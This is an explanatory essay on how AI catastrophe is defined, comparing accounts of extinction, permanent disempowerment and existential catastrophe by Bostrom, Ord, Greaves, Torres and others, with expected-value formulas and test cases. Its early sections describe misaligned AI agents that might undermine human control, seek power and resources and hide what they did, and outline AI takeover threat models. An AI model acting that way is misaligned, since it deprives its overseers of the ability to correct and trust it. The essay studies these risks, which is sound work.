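# Defining AI catastrophe: extinction, permanent disempowerment and curtailed potential

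## The outcomes in dispute and the basic ideas behind them

Warnings of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) cover several outcomes: the death of every human, the survival of humans who have permanently lost control of the future, and a future far worse than the one humanity could have had. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, said that AI "could kill all humans", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In the same week Paul Christiano, a researcher who was joining the board of the rival company OpenAI, wrote in his *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026) that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless it first solved some hard technical problems, and that most people "could die" if humanity lost control.

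Each outcome requires a different argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that showing AI could cause a disaster is not enough to show it could cause extinction. People live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some would probably adapt, so an AI system that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. To argue that humanity could permanently lose control, one has to explain why nobody could ever win it back.

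### Advanced AI and superintelligence

"Advanced AI" is a loose term for the most capable existing systems and the stronger ones that may follow. These systems are general-purpose, meaning each can handle many kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. Many also work as *agents*, which choose their own intermediate steps, act through software tools, check the results and continue without a person approving each step. A plain chatbot answers a question and stops.

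Such systems already do some work at the level of leading experts. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations (which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force) can blow up in finite time, the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

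Researchers usually name two milestones beyond this. The first is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes. OpenAI, in its 2018 charter, defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

Definitions of *superintelligence*, the level above AGI, differ substantially. One widely cited wording, which appears in IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, requires AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban with more than 71,000 signatures, sets almost the same threshold, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar by comparing AI with large organisations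 of humans, since ten thousand engineers working together can build things that the best single engineer cannot.

Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, set a much lower threshold for superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their bill would count any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which, read literally, may already include products on sale. It would also count any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This second test describes a danger more than a level of skill, and a system could meet it while being worse than people at many other tasks.

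None of these definitions implies omnipotence. Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that a superintelligence could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system can excel at mathematics and have almost no influence outside the room where people use it. To turn skill into power, it needs access: permissions, tools, money, or people who act on its output.

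### Misaligned AI

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want. "Goal" here means a result that the system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and does not imply that the system has feelings or consciousness.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such goals can arise. The first is goal misspecification, where developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made the system better at convincing people that it was right, but no more accurate. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where training rewards the right behaviour but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

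The same kinds of error that make an agent miss a coin could be dangerous in a system that can plan, act in the world and work around obstacles. Companies now train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Christiano argues that this could produce agents that undermine human control, gather power and resources and hide what they have done, all in pursuit of goals that merely correlated with reward during training. He thinks recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical possibility.

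More resources and continued operation help with many objectives, so an AI system may pursue them as a means to a mundane goal, even if it has no hatred of humans. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly point out that this does not mean every capable AI system will seek power or resist correction. Whether a system does so depends on its objective and on the limits people place around it.

Alignment also depends on whose wishes set the standard. For Bengio and colleagues, these may be the wishes of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. This can cause confusion, because an AI system that does exactly what a dictator asks is aligned with its user but badly misaligned with almost everybody else. "Obedient" is the clearer word for such a system, because it does not imply that the orders are good.

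### AI takeover

An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems that do not share human values come to hold most of the power in the world. This definition excludes a misaligned system that engineers switch off before it gains that power. It also excludes AI systems that run most of the economy but share human values.

The process could be quick and violent or very gradual. In the gradual version, people and institutions hand over one decision after another to AI systems that seem faster or more reliable. Each step may be sensible on its own, but by the end human institutions still hold formal authority and can no longer change anything that matters. Bengio and colleagues call the erosion of human control through over-reliance on AI *passive loss of control*. They distinguish it from *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine the people overseeing them.

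A takeover changes who holds power, but humans may survive it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly says that if humans lost control and could never regain it, the result need not be extinction, and might be anything from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could also make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if AI systems damaged power grids and communications so badly that no government could function, neither humans nor AI systems would be in charge.

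### Expected value

Some definitions of catastrophe refer to the *expected value* of the future, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Take three futures and give them invented values: 100 for one that goes about as well as it realistically could, 20 for one in which a misaligned AI rules and humans live comfortably, and 0 for extinction. If their probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, the expected value is

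0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 74.

The expected value of humanity's future is 74 before anyone knows which future will occur, though no single future on the list is worth 74. If the AI takes over and humans survive, the expected value falls to 20. On these numbers, the takeover destroys most of the expected value, about 73%.

The result depends heavily on the value of 20 given to comfortable life under AI rule. If that value were 60, the starting figure would be 82 and the loss only about 27%. Anyone who holds that a takeover with survivors would destroy most of the future's expected value therefore implicitly gives that outcome a low value. The scale can also go below zero, for a future so bad that an empty universe would be better.

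### Five questions for a definition

Sienicki and Sienicki sort the worst outcomes into human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses for good any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. These categories overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added. If someone gives extinction a 5% chance and permanent disempowerment a 10% chance, the chance of at least one of them is between 10% and 15%, depending on whether the 10% already includes extinction.

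This list is sensible, but other writers divide the outcomes differently. Most of the disagreement comes from five questions that people tend to answer together.

A definition has to specify whose fate it concerns. This might be the people alive at the time, the people who would have lived later, the species *Homo sapiens*, or humanity in a wider sense that includes whatever descends from it. Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as complete when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, but they concede that calling this the end of humanity's prospects assumes that no successor would carry those prospects forward. Beings that were never human may also matter, including AI systems if they can suffer.

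The number of people harmed is separate from the type of outcome. An event that kills billions is not extinction if some people survive, and a death count leaves out any outcome in which a large and healthy population has lost all say over its future. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) measure severity by how many people an event affects and how much it affects them, so their measure can include harms short of death. However, they leave human disempowerment out of their study because they find it too uncertain.

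Permanence may be the hardest of the five to establish, since nobody can observe it directly. Two ruined societies could look alike a year after a disaster, and one of them might later recover because it had kept its technical knowledge and its ability to organise. A failure to rebuild by some date does not prove that rebuilding is impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence about why recovery would stay out of reach. Stix and colleagues use a more practical idea, persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Persistence is easier to judge in an emergency, but it does not establish permanence, because a harm that is very hard to stop can still end.

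Whether an outcome is bad also depends on what it is compared with. It is bad compared with the present if people end up worse off than they are now, but it may be bad compared with what could have been even if everyone's life improves. If living standards doubled and then stayed there forever when they could have risen a hundredfold, that would be a gain over the present but an enormous loss compared with what was possible. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord use the second comparison, defining existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. This standard is demanding to apply because it requires a view about which futures were really achievable and what would have made them good.

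Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* divides the causes of catastrophe in the usual way, into people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki add careless organisations and competitive pressure to deploy systems too soon, and note that misuse can begin with a system working as intended. A definition of extinction can leave out the cause, since everyone dies whether a rogue AI or a human attacker is responsible, but a definition of AI takeover has to include it because the cause is part of the term. The cause also matters for prevention, because making an AI system better at following its user's wishes does not protect against a user who wishes to do harm.

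A cause need not look like a disaster, either. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of a permanent outcome, E, according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe, C, occurs:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The second term covers routes such as slow, peaceful disempowerment. An estimate based only on wars, plagues and collapsing infrastructure sets that term to zero, which needs justification.

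### Seven test cases

Definitions that sound alike in the abstract often classify particular futures differently. The five questions have different answers in each of the seven futures below. Some of these futures are much more likely than others, but that doesn't affect their usefulness for testing definitions.

1. A misaligned AI kills every human.
2. A misaligned AI rules, while humans live well on Earth and have no say in anything beyond it.
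3. Over several centuries, humans willingly give way to digital descendants, minds that run on computers.
4. A small group of people uses obedient AI to rule the world permanently.
5. The world bans advanced AI for ever and stagnates.
6. An AI-assisted attack kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, and the survivors rebuild.
7. An AI-run civilisation spreads through space and fills it with suffering.

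## Existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential

People survive in most of the seven test cases, and in some they live well. Bostrom introduced the concept of *existential risk* to put the worst futures with survivors in the same category as extinction. An existential risk is the chance that an *existential catastrophe* will happen.

### Bostrom's grid and four classes

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper classified risks by scope, meaning whether the harm falls on one person, a local group or all of humanity, and by intensity. People can recover from an *endurable* harm or find ways to cope with it, while a *terminal* harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal.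 A life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. A Nazi-style empire ruling for a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom counted it as global and endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised both the definition and the grid. The definition now requires extinction to be premature, and the alternative to extinction is "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The new grid has three levels of severity (imperceptible, endurable and crushing), and its scope axis extends beyond global harms to those that affect many generations and those that affect almost all generations. An existential risk is crushing and affects almost every future generation. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of extinction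 research, still uses the 2013 wording.

*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) identifies a flaw in the scope axis of a 2008 version of the grid, which the 2013 version shares. The axis combines how widely a harm spreads geographically with how far it extends across generations, although these are separate questions. A heritable mutation may affect one person today and a great many descendants later, and ageing kills everyone everywhere while the population carries on. Torres therefore requires an existential catastrophe to be global and to last across generations.

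The 2013 paper also sorts existential risks into four classes based on *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature come close to the feasible maximum.

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilisation collapses for good, collapses again and again, or levels off under a world regime that blocks new technology |
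| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but gets only a small part of the value it could have had, and cannot put this right | Machines without consciousness replace people, or a good start decays as rival factions compete |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently | Hostile extraterrestrials attack |

Under this definition, test case 5, in which the world permanently bans advanced AI and stagnates, is an existential catastrophe even if nobody in it is unhappy. Test case 6, in which an attack kills more than 800 million people and the survivors rebuild, is not. Extinction is not always an existential catastrophe either. Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity achieves a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out because the universe has run down.

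### Ord's definition, and a regime with a way out

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. For Ord, losing potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

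This wording is now common in work on AI policy. Stix and colleagues use it to separate "strict" loss of control, where no later action could repair the harm, from "bounded" loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also adopts it and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, which also include risks of several million deaths.

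Ord had co-written a different definition five years before his book. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) opens with the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe, because that is when most of the damage is done. A definition limited to extinction would count only the eruption.

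Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change one detail of the takeover scenario, giving humanity a slight chance of escape, and Bostrom's definition no longer gives a clear answer. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because people would have the same reasons as before to prevent it. It also seems odd to call it one if humanity does escape, because the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential "isn't binary", and they count any event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large share of the future's expected value.

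On this definition, one history can contain several existential catastrophes. The takeover destroys most of the expected value, and later losing the chance of escape would destroy most of what remained. An *existential eucatastrophe* is the opposite, an event that greatly raises expected value. A successful escape would be one, and the origin of life on Earth was probably another.

### From actual value to expected value

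In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the fullest analysis of these definitions, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) uses premature extinction as a benchmark. On this definition, an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anyone dies. Applying the definition requires deciding how to measure how bad an event is.

The simplest measure is actual value. By this measure, an event is an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But nobody could be sure at the time whether such an event had happened. If a dictatorship looked permanent and then fell after ten years, it would turn out never to have been an existential catastrophe. Trivial acts could also qualify. Helping a stranger across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it slightly changed who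 met whom and which children were born, and a century later one of those children founded a permanent tyranny.

Greaves does not think this result is fatal, because nobody could have predicted the tyranny and so nobody would have had a reason to leave the stranger on the kerb. The result is still strange. A definition could avoid it by counting only the harm contained in the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami, but this would exclude the central cases, since most of what extinction destroys is in the centuries that would have followed. A definition could instead count only losses that were reasonably predictable, but predictability is a matter of probability, so such a definition is already close to one based on expected value.

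The expected-value definition can be written as a formula. Let V(now) be the expected value of the future on present evidence, V(C) its expected value if event C happens, and V(X) its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V(now) − V(C) > α × (V(now) − V(X)).

The left side is the loss C would cause. The bracket on the right is the loss immediate extinction would cause, and α (alpha) is the fraction of that loss an event has to reach to count as an existential catastrophe. Measuring from extinction leaves out any value unrelated to humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. Greaves suggests 90% for α but says 50% would also be reasonable, and considers this looseness appropriate because the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague.

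The choice of α can determine whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. In the earlier example, the comfortable AI takeover cut expected value from 74 to 20, with extinction at 0. That is a loss of about 73%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. The essay *Against Maxipok* criticises the rule that avoiding existential catastrophe should come before everything else. A reader's reply to it uses a threshold close to 90%, counting only outcomes less than 10% as good as the alternative.

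Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how hopeful people were beforehand. A pessimist might already have thought the comfortable AI takeover 90% likely and given the remaining 10% to the future worth 100. The expected value was then 28, so the takeover lowers it by only 8, or 29%, and is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. Greaves accepts that the label depends on who is judging and what they know, and notes that an outcome that is already almost certain may not qualify. This is awkward in a public debate, because two people can agree about how good life under the AI would be and still disagree about whether its takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

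The formula also assumes that extinction would be a loss. If the expected future were worse than an empty universe, the right side would be negative, and an event that changed nothing would satisfy the formula. Greaves states this assumption explicitly and says that people who reject it need a different benchmark.

### A dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch

Most writers on the subject refer to lost potential rather than lost expected value. Whether the two differ depends on what "potential" means, and Greaves tests the possible meanings on an imagined case in which a totalitarian government takes over the world. The government's technology makes it very likely to last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it.

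To put numbers on this, suppose that a flourishing future is worth 100, that a future spent entirely under the regime is worth nothing, like extinction, and that before the takeover the flourishing future was practically certain. Afterwards the expected value is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1.

The takeover has destroyed 99% of the expected value, which is enough to count as an existential catastrophe even when α is 90%. But the best possible future is still worth 100, because people might overthrow the regime and flourish.

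If "potential" means the value of the best future that remains possible, this takeover does no damage to humanity's potential. That can't be what people concerned about existential risk have in mind. On this literal reading, perhaps nothing ever reduces humanity's potential, because even after extinction a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in place. The natural reply, that such possibilities are too unlikely to count, already involves weighing futures by their probability.

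Ord considers in a note that "potential" might instead mean how well humanity could expect to do if it took the best course of action open to it. But that course would presumably include any dictators giving up power. Humanity's potential would then remain largely intact under a regime that could step down but never will, even though its refusal to step down is the problem.

Greaves concludes that "potential", understood in a way that handles these cases, is the same thing as expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say "expected value". The escape hatch does show that a definition has to account for probabilities, but the equivalence does not fully hold for Bostrom's classes. Flawed realisation compares a future with what humanity could have achieved, while the formula compares it with what people expected. If humanity was always very likely to get a future worth 5 out of a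 feasible 100, an event that sealed this outcome would reduce expected value only slightly, but Bostrom would still count the result as a flawed realisation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted the same difference, writing that under Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe.

### Secret lock-in

V(C) still needs an exact meaning. It has to be the expected value recalculated on the supposition that C happens. It can't be what people believe about the future after C, because extinction leaves nobody to believe anything, and a well-hidden disaster may leave everyone as hopeful as before. There are two ways of supposing that C happens, and Greaves uses a story called "secret lock-in" to distinguish them.

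Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow. Then the public finds out. It seems natural to call the takeover the existential catastrophe, and the discovery only terrible news about it.

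A barometer illustrates the two ways of supposing that an event happens. *Conditioning* means treating the event as news and working out what else is probably true. If you learn that the needle has dropped, you should expect a storm. *Imaging* means supposing that the event happens, leaving everything it does not cause as it was, and working out what would follow. If the needle were to drop, say because somebody pushed it down, the weather would stay the same.

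Now suppose that before the discovery people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is unbeatable. The future is worth 0 if it is and 80 if it isn't, so the expected value is 0.9 × 80 = 72. The discovery is such strong evidence that anyone who sees it should raise the 10% to 99%. The expected value is then 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, a fall of about 99%, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

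Imaging gives a different answer. Finding some documents does not make the regime any stronger. In the 90% of cases where the resistance could win, it could still win after the discovery, and people would simply be looking at misleading documents. The expected value remains 72, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. (If the news made the resistance give up, the discovery would do harm of its own, and imaging would count that harm.)

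In symbols, let p(w) be the probability of a possible world w, and let D be the discovery. Conditioning sets every world without D to zero and scales up the others:

p(w | D) = p(w) / p(D), for worlds in which D happens.

Imaging moves the probability of each world u to the worlds that would have resulted had D happened there:

p_D(w) = Σ p(u) × c(u, w).

The sum runs over all worlds u, and c(u, w) is the chance that w would have come about if D had happened in u. A world that already contains D keeps its own probability.

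Greaves only mildly prefers imaging, since conditioning would probably not lead anyone to waste effort preventing the discovery. Anything that made bad news about the regime less likely to reach people would also make good news less likely to reach them. Imaging is still the better choice for a term meant to identify disasters, because it distinguishes a disaster from news of it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective chances instead of anyone's evidence, which gives the same verdict. The takeover made the real chance of recovery almost zero, whether or not anyone knew, and the discovery didn't change that chance. But it is hard to say which chances these are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1, and no event changes that. The chances would have to belong to some coarser description of the world, like the one John F. Kennedy used when he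 put the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". It isn't obvious whether that description should come from psychology, political science or something else, so Greaves leans towards using evidence.

A definition based on evidence has trouble with past events. If everyone has known about a permanent dictatorship for thirteen years, supposing that it took power changes no one's expectations, so the formula gives a loss of zero. The obvious fix is to judge an event by the evidence available just before it happened. Greaves's final definition combines evidence with imaging and also requires the loss to be permanent, which rules out an enormous but brief burst of suffering.

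### Whose values, and how much loss?

None of this establishes what makes a future valuable. Bostrom admits that the concept is partly evaluative, like "democracy". A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but classifying some real governments requires taking a political position. He holds that extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive classes, and that only flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. Extinction and stagnation can be recognised without one, but counting stagnation as a catastrophe still requires a value judgement.

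Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that Bostrom's scheme puts a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They trace this to three beliefs they consider rare: that humans should explore becoming something more than human, that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future should dominate our choices. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes the second belief.

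Bostrom can answer that many other moral views also give reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. For example, people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, or owe loyalty to humanity as a shared project. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but much weaker reasons to prevent the peaceful billion-year society.

The expected-value definition handles the objection better, at least in theory. "Value" there means whatever is in fact worth caring about, so someone who sees nothing wrong with the peaceful society can judge that it loses no value and is therefore not a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that writers still substitute their own values, and that abstract wording makes this harder to notice. They credit Bostrom's version with being more open about its commitments. In practice, writers can address this by stating their values along with their verdict.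 The claim that a permanent ban on advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe is incomplete until the speaker says what would be lost and why that matters.

Torres makes a similar complaint about "potential", arguing that no facts could settle what it means. A transhumanist may think humanity fulfils its potential by transcending biology, and an anarcho-primitivist by returning to hunting and gathering. Ord proposes making humanity safe first and then holding a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can protect a potential they have not yet defined. This is too strong as stated, and they concede part of the reply. Almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove good options on nearly any view. People can agree to keep those options open without agreeing on which is best. The objection is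 much more convincing when protecting one option closes another, as when slower AI development lowers the risk of extinction but delays benefits that some people regard as the point of surviving.

Their complaint about thresholds is harder to answer, because the definitions do not specify how severe a loss must be, how likely it must be to last, or how probable the whole event must be before it counts as a risk worth listing. Greaves's α expresses the severity threshold as a number that people can state and dispute, but it does not settle what that number should be, and the two probability thresholds remain unspecified.

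The terminology can also mislead. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, points out that an "existential catastrophe" need not threaten anyone's existence or be a catastrophe that anyone alive would recognise. People might live happily on Earth until the sun dies and never know that one had happened. Arepo also argues that "unrecoverable" sounds like a yes-or-no property when it is a matter of probability. The expected-value definition largely answers this criticism. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about "existential" but keeps the word for continuity with earlier work.

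### Descriptive definitions

One response is to define the outcomes without reference to value, as can be done for premature extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages, partly because some scientific settings discourage evaluative language. Greaves is unconvinced, because scientists can study particular events, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship, without first agreeing on what to call them. A descriptive definition also does not remove disagreement about values, since people will argue over how bad existential catastrophes are instead of which events count as one.

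Cremer and Kemp want separate studies of what causes global catastrophes and what causes extinction. They would leave the ethics of extinction, and the question of which kinds of society are good, to philosophy. They note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, a confusion that this separation might prevent.

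Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) take a similar approach to AI. They treat existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and describe the state of the world by three separate features: whether humans survive, how much civilisational capacity they have, and how much influence they keep over the future. They do not combine these features into one score, so a large, healthy population with no influence and a small band of free survivors are simply in different states.

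This approach is better for estimating probabilities because two forecasters can check whether they mean the same endpoint before they compare numbers. But Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that some value judgements remain. Calling permanent disempowerment existential means deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests they should represent. Their measure of human influence does not specify how that influence is distributed, so it does not by itself settle test case 4, in which a small group rules for ever with obedient AI and everyone else has no say. Test case 5 seems to reach none of their three endpoints, because people who ban advanced AI and stagnate could remain alive, civilised and in charge. Bostrom counts that world as an existential catastrophe because of the potential it gives up.

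## What counts as human extinction if humanity has successors

In its plain sense, human extinction is the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, which is how EA Forum's *Human extinction* defines it. Biologists use "extinction" the same way for other animals. This definition applies whether the world left behind is a dead planet or home to trillions of digital people, but several leading writers on existential risk would not call the second outcome human extinction.

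### How few survivors is too few?

It would be hard to confirm that the last human had died, so forecasters sometimes use a stand-in, such as a world population below a few thousand. A cutoff also has a biological basis, because a very small group lacks the genetic diversity to last. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) puts the minimum viable population between 150 and 40,000 people. A cutoff of 5,000 would count a healthy community of 4,000 as extinct even if its descendants repopulated the planet, but would not count 20,000 scattered survivors as extinct even if they were doomed. This probably matters little for forecasting, since few disasters would leave between 150 and 40,000 survivors.

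The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, thinks that counting survivors misses what people care about. In her view, "humanity" should mean human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity can end while humans are still alive. It would end if a man and a woman survived a catastrophe and could feed themselves but could never rebuild the population. The species would still exist, but few people who worry about extinction would be reassured. Humanity would also end if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or if every human lived a wretched life under a totalitarian world government.

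Using "extinction" to describe billions of people living in misery under a world government seems to stretch the word too far. Those people would still be alive, and this usage would imply that a successful revolt brought humanity back from extinction. Such outcomes can count as existential catastrophes without being called extinction.

### Greaves's repairs

Greaves starts from the simplest possible definition, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species, and then changes it in three ways.

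The first change adds the word "premature", as Bostrom did in 2013, so that dying out when the universe runs down does not count. Greaves does not say how early an extinction must be to count as premature.

The next change replaces "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life", where sentience is the capacity to feel. Greaves argues that humans matter so much, from an impartial point of view, because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to raise living standards and perhaps settle space. On this view, if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into a different species with the same qualities, nothing terrible would have happened. Greaves says the same of replacement by genetically enhanced people, AI or a mutated rival species, provided the newcomers are intelligent and sentient.

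This change excludes some violent replacements of humanity as well as peaceful evolution. In test case 1, a misaligned AI kills every human. If that AI is sentient, intelligent and sentient life continues, so the killing is not an extinction event under the new wording. Greaves claims only that such a replacement *need not* be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, but the new wording excludes it however it happens.

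Finally, "Earth-originating" life replaces life "on Earth", because people who had moved to other planets before Earth became uninhabitable would not be extinct. The new wording also means that an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of life from Earth. The finished definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

"Earth-originating intelligent life" need not have any connection to humans beyond a shared planet. If humans died out and the descendants of crows built a civilisation thirty million years later, it is unclear whether Earth-originating intelligent life would have gone extinct or only been interrupted.

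Greaves acknowledges in a footnote that the sentience condition isn't quite right either. An AI without feelings could replace humanity and then create great numbers of beings who live very well. On this view, whether the long future contains many beings with good lives matters more fundamentally than whether humanity's immediate successor is sentient.

### "Humanity" in the broad sense

Bostrom and Ord reach a similar conclusion by redefining "humanity" instead of "extinction". In *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), Bostrom says that "humanity" does not mean the biological species. If humans evolved into something else, merged with intelligent machines or replaced themselves with such machines, this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be if the new beings had a far worse quality of life. Ord writes about humanity because humans are the only beings known to respond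 to moral reasons, and he says the term should include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. In a 2021 paper on longtermism, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological".

These definitions differ in what they require of a successor. Bostrom's formula, "Earth-originating intelligent life", requires only intelligence and an origin on Earth. Torres points out that a superintelligence that killed everyone would meet both conditions, so humanity would technically have survived. Yet Bostrom lists that outcome as an example of human extinction, which fits the ordinary meaning of "extinction" better than it fits the formula. Bostrom can still count the case as an existential catastrophe, because the definition also covers lost potential.

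Greaves and MacAskill's version is more demanding because the killer would have to be descended from humanity and have comparable moral status. Torres observes that even under this version, if the killer met both conditions, the deaths of more than eight billion people would be a horrible catastrophe but not an extinction.

### Torres's kinds of extinction

Torres, who wrote the book-length history *Human Extinction* (2024), separates outcomes that the broad definitions run together. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, mentions at least six kinds of extinction and defines the three that matter most for AI:

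- *Terminal extinction*: *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever.
- *Final extinction*: *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction*: humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

If an AI killed everyone in order to turn the world's matter into paperclips, that would be terminal extinction, because the species would be gone, but not final extinction, because the AI would be humanity's successor. Anyone who thinks a successor should do something more worthwhile than make paperclips would also call it normative extinction.

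Torres argues that many prominent people who warn about extinction fear only the final and normative kinds, and would welcome the end of the species if the right successors replaced it. Public statements can obscure this difference. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a statement calling for the world to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", without specifying whose extinction. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what they mean by "human extinction".

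"Meaningless" is a little strong, because people on both sides of this dispute oppose killing everyone alive, which is what most warnings about AI describe. Torres applies the label "pro-extinctionist" to transhumanists and longtermists who accept posthuman successors, but that label needs care too. Ord suggests that preserving humanity forever exactly as it is now might squander most of its potential. Someone can believe that and still want every living person, and anyone who prefers to stay as they are, to be safe. The label does fit people who actively want the species to end, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who cheerfully concluded that the human race was in its last century and suggested ways to help the process along.

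### The willing handover and its variants

In test case 3, humans willingly give way to digital descendants over several centuries. Changing one detail at a time shows how much the definitions differ. No biological humans remain in any of the futures below.

| Future | Terminal | Final | Normative | Greaves's extinction definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans willingly give way to conscious digital descendants who live well | Yes | No | No | No |
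| The same beings kill the humans and take over | Yes | No | Only if a worthy successor must not have killed its predecessors | No |
| The successors have no consciousness | Yes | No | Yes, for anyone who thinks value requires consciousness | Yes |
| The successors are conscious but have alien values | Yes | No | Depends on which values a successor ought to have | No |
| Every human uploads | Yes | No | No, if the uploads are conscious | No, if the uploads are conscious |

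Finneron-Burns would call all five extinction, because none of them contains human bodies.

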